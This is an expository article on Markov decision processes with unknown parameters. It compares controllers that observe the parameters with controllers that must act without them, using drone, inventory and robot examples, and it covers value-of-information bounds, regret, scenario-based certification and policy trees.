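# Policies that observe the environment's parameters and policies that must work without them

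## What does it mean for a controller to observe its environment's parameters?

A controller is a rule that picks actions for a system, such as which way a drone flies, what dose a patient gets, or when a radio resends a packet. To design one by calculation, an engineer needs a model of how the system responds to each action. That model usually contains numbers that nobody knows in advance, such as wind strength or the rate at which a network loses packets. These numbers are the environment's parameters. Some design methods assume that the controller will receive the parameters before it acts, so it can follow one plan in a light wind and another in a gale. Other methods look for a single plan that must work in every wind. The two assumptions lead to different mathematics, and a guarantee that holds under the first may not hold for a controller that never receives the parameters.

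### The drone and its model

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) models a drone that must carry a payload from one end of a valley to the other without hitting anything. The model divides the valley into a three-dimensional grid of cells. At each step the drone flies one cell north, south, east, west, up or down. With some probability p, which depends on the wind speed, the wind also pushes it one cell downwind. The same command can therefore take the drone to either of two cells, and on a route that passes close to an obstacle, the chance of a collision depends on p.

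This is an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for making a sequence of decisions when outcomes depend on chance. An MDP consists of a set of states (one of which is the starting state), a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Many MDPs also attach a reward to each state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. The drone's state consists of its position, the current weather (sunny or stormy), and the general wind direction in the valley.

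A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, chooses which action to take. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), defines a policy in its most general form as a function that takes the history of states and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a randomised policy may spread it over several. When the transition probabilities are known and the goal is a common one, such as maximising the probability of reaching a target, some policy that is both memoryless and deterministic is optimal, and it can be written as a table with one action per state. Much of the difficulty with unknown parameters arises because a policy this simple is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

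### From one MDP to a family

Nobody can fill in p for the drone without knowing the weather. A parametric MDP leaves such numbers open and writes the transition probabilities as expressions in them: p for a push by the wind, 1 − p for none. The symbol θ stands for the full list of parameters, which can be long. The drone model that Badings and colleagues test has 900, because the weather acts differently in different zones of the valley. Fixing θ turns the parametric MDP into one ordinary MDP, and the word "environment" means that single MDP. A parametric MDP is thus a family of environments with the same states and actions but different odds. (Values of θ that would produce a "probability" above one don't count as members.)

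One parameter can appear in many transitions. The same wind acts on every cell of a zone, and a network's loss rate is the same whether the protocol is probing the channel or sending real data. Badings and colleagues choose parametric models because letting the wind differ freely from state to state is unrealistic and makes the drone look less capable than it is.

The setup also includes a probability distribution ℙ over θ. Historical weather records indicate how often each kind of day occurs, and each day's flight corresponds to one draw from ℙ. The engineer needs only independent samples from ℙ, not a formula for it.

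There are now two layers of chance. The distribution ℙ determines which environment the drone meets on a given day, and the transition probabilities within that environment determine where each gust sends it. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses J(π, θ) to denote the performance of policy π in environment θ, which helps keep the two layers separate. For the drone, J(π, θ) could be the probability of reaching the target safely. It already accounts for the gusts, so it is a single number once π and θ are fixed, but it varies from day to day because θ does.

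### The two kinds of policy

Write h for the history up to the present state. A parameter-observing policy is a function σ(θ, h): it receives the parameters along with the history, and may behave quite differently for each θ. A parameter-blind policy is a function π(h) of the history alone. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, express blindness as a constraint. For any two parameter values θ and θ′, and any history h that can occur under both, the policy must return the same distribution over actions:

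π(θ, h) = π(θ′, h).

The clause about histories that can occur under both values matters because observing an event that is impossible under θ′ rules θ′ out, and the policy is allowed to act on that information.

A parameter-observing policy is a collection of ordinary policies, one per environment, which need not resemble each other. For the usual goals, each can be a memoryless table, since fixing θ leaves an MDP with known probabilities. The engineer does not have to prepare all the tables in advance and can compute the right one once θ is observed. Every blind policy is also an observing policy that ignores θ, so by any given measure the best observing policy does at least as well as the best blind one. How much better it does depends on the problem.

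Badings and colleagues explicitly assume that "the parameter values are observable, and hence known when synthesizing a strategy", and they allow a different strategy in every environment. In their example, the operators see the weather on the day of the flight and adapt the plan to it. Other work can make the same assumption implicitly. As Badings (2025) points out in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, anyone who plots the best achievable performance, max over π of J(π, θ), against θ has let the policy change with θ.

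Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, object that earlier approaches "required full knowledge of the parameter sets at runtime". They want one policy that works "with no explicit parameter knowledge". Part of their objection is practical, since somebody has to measure θ on the spot and then solve an MDP before take-off. They also object to what the guarantee covers. Badings and colleagues bound the probability that a suitable policy exists for a new θ, whereas Rickard and colleagues want a bound for a policy the engineer already has.

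Both approaches are reasonable in their own drone examples. If a weather station reports everything that matters, using one plan for all days wastes information. Schnitzer and colleagues instead consider conditions that may vary over time and be hard to observe exactly. Their robust policy may take a long detour through a less cluttered part of the valley whatever the weather, even on calm days when the short route would have been safe.

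A blind policy doesn't receive θ, but it may still work out a good deal about it. A policy with memory can infer the wind from the history of pushes on the drone, and Arming and colleagues give a small model in which a policy that uses its history this way beats every memoryless policy. The designer of a blind policy may know the whole family of environments and even ℙ, but not which environment the drone will meet. Defining blindness by what the policy receives makes some borderline designs easy to classify. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) compute a finite set of memoryless policies offline and let a selector choose among them as evidence accumulates. The combination is parameter-blind, however well it adapts, because the selector works from observations and never receives θ.

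Randomisation is also more complicated when a policy cannot observe the parameters θ. Rickard and colleagues distinguish mixed policies, which randomly choose a complete table of actions at the start of the run and follow it throughout, from behavioural policies, which randomly choose an action at each state as the run proceeds. In a single MDP, a memoryless behavioural policy can always reproduce the effect of a mixed one. In a family of MDPs, no single memoryless behavioural policy may do so for every θ, because the action probabilities needed at each state depend on how likely the system is to reach that state, which depends on θ.

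### When θ becomes known

If the engineer knows θ at design time, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. Knowing θ is different from being able to choose it, though the literature sometimes groups the two together. Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova (2017), in *Exploring Schedulers in Parametric MDPs*, distinguish scenarios with and without access to the parameters. Under "access" they include both searching for the most favourable parameter values and finding the best performance for each value. The first task makes sense for a component that the engineer can tune, but only the second applies to the wind, which the engineer can't control.

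In the next case, θ is unknown at design time but becomes known just before the run, as with the drone of Badings and colleagues. A parameter-observing policy fits this case best.

θ may also come to light during the run. If a sensor delivers it partway through, the controller has to act blind until then and can switch to a table for the right environment afterwards. If there is no such sensor, the controller has only its history to go on. A period of experiment before deployment gives something in between. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) assumes one true environment with an unknown θ, uses sampled interactions to narrow down its dynamics, and then computes a policy that is robust to the uncertainty that remains. What remains is again a blind problem, over a smaller set of possibilities.

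Finally, θ may never become known. Arming and colleagues (2018) give fault rates and input disturbances as examples of quantities that are often unavailable at design time or impossible to measure directly while the system runs.

What the designer knows about the sample environments is separate from what the controller receives in operation. Rickard and colleagues know θ exactly for every environment they use to compute their policy, while Schnitzer and colleagues have to estimate each sample environment from recorded trajectories. Both deploy a blind policy.

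### A fixed θ and a changing one

So far, chance has drawn θ once, before the run, and θ has then stayed fixed throughout. Suilen and colleagues call this static uncertainty. In robust control, an imagined opponent called "nature" picks the transition probabilities. Nature chooses them once under static uncertainty, but may choose again at every step under dynamic uncertainty.

In the drone example, the wind changes during the day, but the parameters θ stay fixed. Badings and colleagues put the current weather and wind direction into the state, which every policy can observe. The parameters describe how strongly the weather affects the drone in each zone and how the weather is likely to change. A parameter-blind policy can therefore observe the current wind direction, but not the probability that the wind will push the drone off course in its current zone or that the storm will pass.

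When θ drifts, a measurement taken before take-off becomes outdated, so a parameter-observing policy needs a new reading at each step. A blind policy that infers θ from its history has a similar problem, because old observations may come from conditions that no longer hold.

### Three ways to score a policy

J(π, θ) has a different value for each environment, so comparing policies requires reducing these values to one number per policy. Three ways of doing this are common.

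The worst-case value of a policy π is the minimum of J(π, θ) over all θ. Computing it requires a range of possible parameters but no distribution over them. If the range includes a rare storm in which no policy can succeed, every policy gets the same low score. Engelen and colleagues raise this objection and instead measure regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the given environment.

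Arming et al. (2018) optimise the average, which is the integral of J(π, θ) over ℙ. This average depends on ℙ, and good performance at common parameter values can hide very poor performance at rare ones.

The third objective is the share of θ values, weighted by ℙ, on which the policy meets a target λ:

ℙ{θ : J(π, θ) ≥ λ}.

The two layers of chance appear here as two percentages. A buyer might require that the drone reach its destination with probability at least 0.9, on at least 90% of days. Schnitzer and colleagues use the complement of the second percentage, the violation risk, which is the probability of meeting an environment where the policy misses its performance target. Rickard and colleagues fix the acceptable risk first and then maximize λ.

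These objectives can favor different routes. Suppose the valley has only two. The short one succeeds with probability 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4. The detour succeeds with probability 0.7 regardless of the wind.

| Policy | Worst case | Average | Share of θ with success of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route (blind) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Always the detour (blind) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% |
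| Short route if θ ≤ 0.3, otherwise the detour (observing) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 25% |

The detour does better in the worst case, but the short route does better on average. Which route has the higher share depends on the target. When the target is lowered from 0.9 to 0.65, the detour leads by 100% to 87.5%. A blind drone must accept a worse result in at least one column. The observing drone at least matches the better blind policy in every column, although its advantage on the average is slight here.

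In symbols, the two assumptions differ in where the choice of policy stands. With observation, the best achievable share is

ℙ{θ : max over π of J(π, θ) ≥ λ},

which Badings and colleagues call the satisfaction probability. Without observation it is

max over π of ℙ{θ : J(π, θ) ≥ λ}.

Suppose that on half of all days the drone can fly safely only along the left side of the valley, and on the other half only along the right. Suppose also that it must choose a side before it feels any wind. If the target is near-certain success, the first expression equals 100% and the second equals 50%.

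## How much can knowing the parameters gain?

In the valley where the left side is safe on some days and the right side on others, the observing drone has an advantage because it can pick its side after it receives θ. Its situation is described by "for every θ there is a policy that succeeds." A drone that must settle on one rule beforehand needs a stronger statement to hold, "there is a policy that succeeds for every θ." The second statement implies the first, because the same policy can be used for each θ. The first doesn't imply the second, just as a caretaker can have a key to every room without having a master key.

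### Why observing never does worse

Write V(θ) for the maximum of J(π, θ) over all policies π, which is the best performance possible in environment θ. An observing policy can reach V(θ) in every environment. That a blind policy can't beat its worst case takes two lines to prove:

1. For any blind policy π, J(π, θ) ≤ V(θ) at every θ, so min over θ of J(π, θ) ≤ min over θ of V(θ).
2. Line 1 holds for every π, including the best one, so max over π of min over θ of J(π, θ) ≤ min over θ of max over π of J(π, θ).

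The inequality J(π, θ) ≤ V(θ) also implies that the observing policy does at least as well as the blind one on the other two scores. For the average, this follows from averaging both sides over ℙ. The other score is the share of θ values on which a policy meets a target λ. If J(π, θ) ≥ λ, then V(θ) ≥ λ, so the observing policy meets the target wherever the blind one does.

Badings and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability, but only the upper bound also applies to a blind drone. If the upper bound is 80%, no blind policy can meet the target on more than 80% of θ values. A lower bound of 80% doesn't guarantee that any blind policy will do that well.

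### Two routes and two winds

Suppose a drone must choose between two routes before it feels any wind. Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 in a north wind and 0.3 in a south wind. Route B succeeds with probability 0.2 in a north wind and 0.8 in a south wind. The two winds are equally likely in the averages below.

| Policy | North | South | Worst case | Average | Winds with success of at least 0.8 |
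|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (blind) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | North |
| Always B (blind) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | South |
| A or B by a fair coin (blind) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Neither |
| A in north wind, B in south (observing) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Both |

The coin raises the blind drone's worst case from 0.30 to 0.55, and no other randomisation does better. If the drone takes A with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.7q in a north wind and 0.8 − 0.5q in a south wind. The first probability rises with q and the second falls, so the worst case is best where they are equal, at q = 0.5. Randomising doesn't improve the average, which is linear in q and so is highest when the drone always takes the same route. Nor does it help with the target of 0.8. A blind drone meets that target in a south wind only if it always takes B, and then it succeeds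 with probability only 0.2 in a north wind.

If there are n environments and performance can't be negative, knowing θ can multiply worst-case or average performance by at most n. A blind drone can pick one of the n environments at random, with equal chances, and follow the best policy for it. It guesses right one time in n, so in every environment it achieves at least V(θ)/n. A valley with n corridors, only one of which is safe on any given day, reaches the limit when each corridor is equally likely to be the safe one. The argument gives no limit for a parameter like wind speed, which can take infinitely many values.

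### What a forecast is worth

Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with random data, has names for these two situations. In *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming*, Madansky (1959) distinguishes "wait-and-see" problems, where the planner observes the random quantities before optimising, from "here-and-now" problems, where the planner must fix a decision first. A policy that observes θ is in the wait-and-see situation.

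In Madansky's example, a factory has 100 items in stock. Shipping an item to an outlet costs $1. Demand at the outlet is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 120, and the factory must cover any shortfall by buying locally at $2 an item. Surplus items are worth nothing. If the factory ships x items before it learns the demand, with x between 70 and 120, its expected cost is x + (120 − x)²/50 dollars. Expected cost is lowest at x = 95, where it is $107.50.

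A factory that knew the demand would ship exactly that many items, but when demand exceeded its stock of 100, it would still have to buy the rest at $2 each. Its expected cost would be $99, so knowing the demand is worth $8.50. Madansky puts the expected cost at $95, the average demand at $1 apiece, because he ignores the stock limit.

The example counts costs, so the inequality is reversed and the wait-and-see cost is at most the here-and-now cost. Madansky adds a third term, the expected cost of a plan designed for the average demand, which is at least the here-and-now cost. In the factory example, the here-and-now cost and the expected cost of that plan happen to be equal. Madansky returned to the relation between the wait-and-see and here-and-now problems in *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* (1960).

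The difference between the wait-and-see and here-and-now values is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). For a parameter θ and a performance measure to be maximised, it is

EVPI = E[V(θ)] − max over π of E[J(π, θ)],

where E stands for the average over ℙ. In the two-route example it equals 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. As *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) points out, this sets a ceiling on what any survey or investigation is worth paying for. If each successful flight earns $1,000, the operator shouldn't pay more than $250 per flight for a wind forecast, and an unreliable forecast is worth less.

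Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, apply the same measure to a finite set of MDPs that must share one policy. In their machine-maintenance problems, the EVPI shrinks as the transition probabilities of the different MDPs become more alike. They also measure how much the planner gains by optimising over all the MDPs together instead of solving a single MDP with averaged probabilities. When the MDPs are fairly similar, that gain is small, but the EVPI can still be considerable, so the planner may benefit much more from measuring θ than from optimising more carefully. Steimle and colleagues allow only policies that depend on the current state and time, so a blind policy that remembers what has happened so far might capture some of the value they attribute to information.

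### Regret

The EVPI is an average over environments. Regret makes the same comparison in one environment at a time:

R(π, θ) = V(θ) − J(π, θ).

The benchmark V(θ) is the performance of the best observing policy, so regret is never negative. The average regret over ℙ is E[V(θ)] − E[J(π, θ)]. Since π doesn't affect the first term, the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average performance. Its average regret is the EVPI.

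Minimising the largest regret can lead to a different policy from maximising the worst-case value. In the two-route example, a drone that takes A with probability q has a regret of 0.7(1 − q) in a north wind and 0.5q in a south wind. These are equal at q = 7/12, where both are about 0.29. The fair coin, which maximises the worst-case value, has a regret of 0.35 in a north wind. The regret-minimising drone takes A more often because choosing the wrong route causes more regret in a north wind (0.7) than in a south wind (0.5).

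The largest possible EVPI is also about 0.29, reached when north winds occur five times in twelve. So an operator who knows nothing about the local climate can be sure that a forecast adds no more than about 0.29 to the average chance of success. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that the smallest achievable maximum regret equals the largest EVPI whenever the environments and deterministic policies are finite in number and blind policies may randomise.

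Regret has a weakness as a measure of a design because the benchmark may be unattainable. A maximum regret of 0.29 looks poor, even though no blind policy has a smaller one. To judge a blind policy fairly, the engineer needs to know how well the best blind policy does, which is often too hard to compute.

### Using the observing value as a bound

The observing value is usually much easier to compute, because it only requires solving separate MDPs with known probabilities. It is an upper bound on the value of the best blind policy, so if a blind policy already comes close to it, further searching can't improve that policy much. Steimle and colleagues use this idea in a search method. They start with a separate optimal policy for each MDP, then require the same action in all the MDPs for one state and time after another. They abandon a line of search whenever its upper bound falls below the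 value of the best shared policy found so far.

But when information is valuable, the bound can be far above what any blind policy could achieve. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, tighten it by penalizing the policy for using information it shouldn't have. Their method applies whenever decisions may depend only on what the decision maker knows at the time, which includes the case where the policy is blind to θ. In one option-pricing example, they reveal future interest rates and volatilities in advance but not the stock price. An observing drone similarly knows θ but not where each gust will send it.

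The charge, or penalty, is a function z(σ, θ) of the policy and the parameters. It can take almost any form, as long as no blind policy pays a positive amount on average. For every blind policy π,

E[J(π, θ)] ≤ E[J(π, θ) − z(π, θ)] ≤ max over observing σ of E[J(σ, θ) − z(σ, θ)].

The first step holds because the average charge to π is zero or negative. The second holds because every blind policy is also an observing policy. Setting z to zero recovers the original bound.

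In the two-route drone example, we can subtract 0.3 from the score for route A in a north wind and add 0.3 in a south wind, then do the reverse for route B. The two winds are equally likely, so these adjustments average to zero on either route for a blind drone. After the adjustments, A scores 0.6 in either wind and B scores 0.5, so an observing drone gains nothing by looking at the wind. The upper bound drops from 0.85 to 0.60, exactly the best blind average. Adjustments half as large would give a looser but still valid bound of 0.70.

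Each charge here is a route's success probability in the actual wind minus its average over both winds. Brown and colleagues build penalties for longer problems the same way: they take an estimate of future value and subtract its expectation given what the decision maker actually knows. If the estimate is the true optimal value, the bound is exact. Finding that value requires solving the original problem, so in practice the estimate is approximate. A poor estimate makes the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

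Brown and Smith (2022), in a review with the same title, test such bounds on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A manager orders stock over five periods while the ordering cost and the average demand each move among three levels. The manager knows the current levels but not the future ones. The table gives the lowest expected cost for planners who know more than the manager, under two kinds of random demand.

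| What the planner knows in advance | Less variable demand | More variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the manager's true optimum) | 348.69 | 644.45 |
| All future cost and demand levels | 346.15 | 636.65 |
| All future levels and the exact demands | 300.00 | 300.00 |
| Everything, but with a penalty | 347.23 | 634.82 |

The future levels correspond to θ here, and knowing them saves only about 1% of the cost. Knowing the exact demands as well saves 14% in one case and more than half in the other. So most of the value of perfect information in this problem comes from foreseeing chance events, which measuring the parameters would not make possible. A simple penalty that cancels the benefit of knowing each period's demand within that period brings the bound to within 2% of the true optimum.

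This manager observes the current demand levels, so the 1% probably understates what θ would be worth to one who does not. Brown and Smith note that hiding the demand level would raise the manager's cost somewhat but leave the bounds in the table unchanged.

The bounds can also help researchers find better policies. In a related inventory problem, Brown and colleagues compared a simple ordering rule with the choices of a planner who had advance knowledge. The planner cut orders before demand fell, whereas orders under the simple rule stayed too high. This suggested a better rule, which accounts for the chance that demand will fall but doesn't require knowing when.

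### When the gap is zero

Knowing θ gains nothing if one policy is the best in every environment. Suppose route B's chance of success in a south wind were 0.25 instead of 0.8. Route A would then be the better choice in both winds. The wind would still greatly affect the drone's chance of success, which would be 0.9 on some days and 0.3 on others, but a forecast would not help because it would never change the choice of route.

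Regret can't be negative, so the average gap is zero only if regret is zero in every environment, except possibly on a set of θ values with zero probability.

The worst-case gap is easier to close. In the earlier valley with a short route and a detour, always taking the detour matches the observing drone's worst case of 0.70, even though the short route is better on three days out of four. Under standard conditions, the gap also disappears when the unknown probabilities at different states can vary independently. If the goal is to meet a performance target, there is no gap as long as one policy meets the target in every environment where any policy can, even if it performs far below the best policy.

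## How is a policy found and certified when the parameters will be observed?

A controller that receives θ before it acts can treat each environment as a separate problem. What the drone does in a gale doesn't limit what it may do in a light wind, so the engineer never has to trade one environment off against another. Each problem is an ordinary MDP, for which a memoryless deterministic policy is enough. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, recall that an algorithm can compute V(θ), the highest achievable probability of reaching a target, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

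The calculation gives each state s a number x(s), the best chance of reaching the target from there. It is 1 at the target and 0 wherever the target is out of reach. Everywhere else,

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P uses the observed θ. A linear program solves these equations. An optimal policy takes a maximising action in each state, with ties broken so that the system keeps making progress. Model checkers, programs that compute such probabilities automatically, do this routinely.

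The engineer still can't solve every environment in advance, because a parameter like wind strength has infinitely many values. But a buyer may want to know before any flight how often the drone will be able to do its job, and an operator may want policies ready before observing θ.

### Bounding the share of good days

Badings and colleagues address the buyer's question. They bound the satisfaction probability, which is the share of θ values for which V(θ) reaches a target λ. Their procedure has four steps:

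1. Draw N independent values of θ from ℙ.
2. Solve the MDP for each of them, which gives N values of V(θ).
3. Count the failures k, the environments where even the best policy misses the target.
4. Convert N, k and a chosen confidence level β into a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

This method applies the scenario approach, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them and bounds the risk of violating a new one. Besides the gusts and the choice of day, the sample itself is random, and the confidence level β accounts for this. An engineer might happen to draw 100 calm days from a stormy climate and get a bound that is too high. With β = 0.99, the bound is too high in at most 1% of repetitions of the whole procedure.

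Badings and colleagues prove two theorems. Theorem 1 applies when the engineer sets the target after seeing the results. Let λ* be the lowest of the N sampled values of V(θ), so that every sample passes. Then, with confidence at least β,

ℙ{θ : V(θ) ≥ λ*} ≥ (1 − β)^(1/N).

For N = 100 and β = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.01^(1/100), or about 0.955. So, with 99% confidence, on at least 95.5% of all days the drone can do at least as well as it can on the worst of the 100 sampled days. This is false only if all 100 sampled days fell within the best 95.5% of all days, and the chance of that is 0.955^100, or about 0.01.

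Drawing more samples raises the guaranteed share but tends to make λ* worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare storm. Badings and colleagues repeated the exercise ten thousand times on a model of a network protocol. The thresholds from 10,000 samples were worse on average than those from 1,000, though they varied less.

Theorem 2 applies when λ is fixed beforehand, as it would be in a contract, and some samples may fail. With confidence at least β, the satisfaction probability is at least t, where t solves

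(1 − β)/N = Σ C(N, i) · (1 − t)^i · t^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true satisfaction probability were t. The bound is therefore a value of t so low that so few failures would be extremely unlikely. If all N samples fail, the bound is zero. With 20 failures in 100 samples, the bound is 0.622 at 99% confidence, well below the observed satisfaction rate of 80%.

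With no failures in 100 samples, Theorem 2 gives 0.912, compared with 0.955 from Theorem 1. The difference comes from the division by N on the left-hand side, which makes Theorem 2's bound lower than necessary. Once λ is fixed, each sample either passes or fails, so the standard exact confidence bound for a proportion, due to Clopper and Pearson, applies. It has no such division, and gives 0.955 with no failures and about 0.69 with 20. The difference matters much less with thousands of samples.

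The method first appeared in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* by Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019). Badings and colleagues later corrected a technical error in it, and the correction made the bounds for samples with failures slightly more conservative.

### Why the size of the model doesn't matter

The number of states or parameters appears in neither theorem. Each environment, however large, contributes one number to the calculation, and Theorem 2 uses only whether that number reaches λ. The unknown quantity is a single proportion, as in an opinion poll, where a larger country doesn't require a larger random sample.

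The engineer doesn't have to cover the parameter space either. That would be infeasible for the 900-parameter drone, because even a grid with two values per parameter would have 2^900 points. Badings and colleagues compare their method with parameter lifting, which divides the parameter range into regions and bounds the performance in each. Parameter lifting can't handle more than tens of parameters, but it shows which regions fail, whereas the sampling bound gives only their total share.

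Theorem 1 also gives the number of samples needed for a share η, which is log(1 − β)/log η, rounded up. At 99% confidence, 44 samples guarantee a share of 90%, and 459 guarantee 99%. Raising the confidence to 99.99% only doubles these numbers.

The time needed to solve each environment depends on the model. Badings and colleagues used standard test models ranging from 272 states to 8.4 million, and solving 1,000 samples took them from a tenth of a second to more than two and a half minutes.

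### The drone study

The drone model has about 10,000 states. Badings and colleagues set λ at 0.9, so a day meets the requirement if some policy has at least a 90% chance of reaching the goal safely. They tried three weather distributions: a uniform one, one where the wind is twice as likely to push the drone north as in any other direction, and one that favors west in the same way. The simulated flights show why a separate policy for each environment helps. When the wind tends to blow north, the drone flies close to one obstacle, but when it tends to blow west, the drone keeps well away because a gust could push it into the obstacle.

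The table gives bounds on the satisfaction probability, each at 99.99% confidence. The upper bounds come from applying the same theorem to the failures. If at least 5.4% of days fail, at most 94.6% pass.

| Weather distribution | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.906 | 0.946 |
| Stronger northward wind | 0.770 | 0.832 |
| Stronger westward wind | 0.768 | 0.831 |

A buyer who wants the drone to meet its target on at least 90% of days can accept it for the uniform climate. The upper bounds rule it out for the other two climates, even with perfect knowledge of θ. Lowering the confidence level to 90% would raise the first lower bound only slightly, from 0.906 to 0.911.

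The paper's text gives 1,000 samples per distribution, but the heading of its results table gives 5,000. The bounds for the uniform climate are 0.04 apart, and with 1,000 samples Theorem 2 would have given a gap about twice as wide. The figures must therefore come from 5,000 samples per distribution, of which roughly 360 failed under the uniform distribution.

### What the certificate covers

A lower bound of 0.906 means that on a new day, a good enough policy exists with probability at least 0.906. Cubuktepe and colleagues explicitly define their problem as finding "the probability with which there exists a policy" that meets the specification. The certificate doesn't supply that policy. The procedure computes thousands of policies, but each is optimal for its own sample, and neither theorem covers using one day's policy in another day's weather.

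The operator therefore has to measure θ on the day and solve one more MDP. That is a small burden for this drone. Badings and colleagues needed 9.5 minutes to process 5,000 samples on a 32-core computer, or about a tenth of a second per environment. The solution also gives V(θ) for that day, so the operator learns before take-off whether the day is a bad one and, if so, can keep the drone on the ground. The certificate is mainly useful earlier, when someone has to decide whether to buy or approve the drone without knowing what weather it will meet.

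The guarantee requires the samples to be independent draws from the distribution that the drone will face. Samples from consecutive days in July wouldn't qualify. It also assumes that the operator will read θ correctly and that the model is accurate once θ is known.

An engineer may also want to know which days are bad, not only how many. Computing success as an exact function of θ is often impractical because the result tends to be a ratio of polynomials of very high degree. In *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023) instead fit a simple polynomial to sampled values. With a chosen confidence, the polynomial is within a stated margin of the true value for all but a small share of θ values. Their method covers Markov chains, which are MDPs with no choice of action. They expect it to extend to MDPs if the policy may change with θ, but leave the details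 to future work.

### Preparing policies in advance

Solving an MDP after θ is observed isn't always practical. The model may be too large for the onboard computer, or a sensor may deliver θ mid-flight, when there is no time to calculate. In these cases, the engineer can prepare a map from θ to policies beforehand, so the controller only has to look up the right one.

The most direct way to build such a map is to list every policy. SEA-PARAM, a tool that Arming and colleagues presented in 2017, goes through all the memoryless deterministic policies and computes the success probability of each as a function of θ. They built it for controllers that cannot observe the parameters, but a controller that can observe them can use the same list and pick the policy with the highest success probability at the observed θ. In the earlier valley example with a short route and a detour, the two functions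 cross at θ = 0.3, so the map has two entries.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A robot moving on a 4 × 4 grid with a single parameter already has about 4.5 million policies, with two million different functions among them. SEA-PARAM took 25 hours to compute those functions on a 40-core machine.

As Liu and colleagues describe it, an alternative method published by Hahn, Han and Zhang in 2011 cuts the parameter range into boxes and tries to show that one decision is optimal throughout each box. Where this fails, the algorithm can cut the box into smaller ones. This avoids listing policies that are never optimal, but the list can still be very long. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that a model with n + 2 states may need 2^n policies to have an optimal one for every θ.

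Suppose a drone must pass n junctions in a row, and junction i has its own parameter θᵢ between 0 and 1. Going left succeeds with probability θᵢ and going right with probability 1 − θᵢ, and any failure ends the flight. Left is better when θᵢ is above one half, and right when it is below, so every combination of lefts and rights is the only optimal policy for some θ. With 30 junctions, a complete map needs more than a billion policies. A simple rule describes this map, but most models don't have a rule this obvious. When the number of parameters is fixed, a computer can at least check in polynomial time whether a given set of policies is complete.

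### Covering a family with a few good policies

A map can be much smaller if its policies only have to meet a target. In *Policies Grow on Trees*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024) build such maps for finite families of MDPs. In their example, a robot brings coffee to a desk in a room laid out as a 6 × 6 grid. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.91 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.03. A chair stands in one of 12 places, and the robot scans the room for it on entering. The target is a 99% chance of reaching the desk without hitting the chair.

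The result is a policy tree. Each branching divides the chair's possible positions, and each leaf holds either one policy that meets the target for all the remaining positions or a note that no policy can. For example, the robot goes along the left wall if the chair is on the right, but no policy reaches 99% if the chair is near the entrance.

To build the tree, the algorithm starts with the whole family and sets up a game between the robot and an imagined opponent. At each step the robot picks a move, and the opponent then picks the environment that determines the outcome. If the robot can still reach the desk with probability 99%, its policy works in every environment of the family, because the opponent could have chosen to leave the chair in one place. The algorithm then stores the policy in a leaf.

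If the robot loses the game, a good policy for the whole family may still exist, because the opponent can move the chair to block whichever route the robot has taken, while in each actual environment the chair stays in one place. So the algorithm next lets the robot choose the environment at every step instead. If the robot still falls short of 99%, no environment in the family has a good enough policy. Otherwise the algorithm splits the family in two and repeats both tests on each half. In the worst case it ends up with single environments, where the opponent has no choice and the game is an ordinary MDP.

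Once the tree is complete, the algorithm merges policies that don't conflict in any state they can both reach. In one model of a rover, this reduced 38,000 policies to 69.

In one test model, Andriushchenko and colleagues covered 94 million MDPs with 246 policies in under 30 minutes. Solving the MDPs one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. In most of their test models, the number of leaves in the tree was less than 1% of the number of MDPs.

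The method works badly when the imagined opponent is much stronger than any real environment. In one test, a robot must deliver coffee to four desks whose locations vary. A single policy that visits every cell of the room succeeds wherever the desks are. But in the game, the opponent can always move a desk out of the robot's way, so the algorithm can't find this policy for any family of two or more environments. It produced 2,238 policies for about 7,000 environments and took roughly five times as long as solving each environment individually.

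Policy trees also require a finite list of environments. An engineer could include wind strength by listing values for it, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the values in between. Parameter lifting sets up a similar game over continuous ranges, although Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it doesn't extract the policies.

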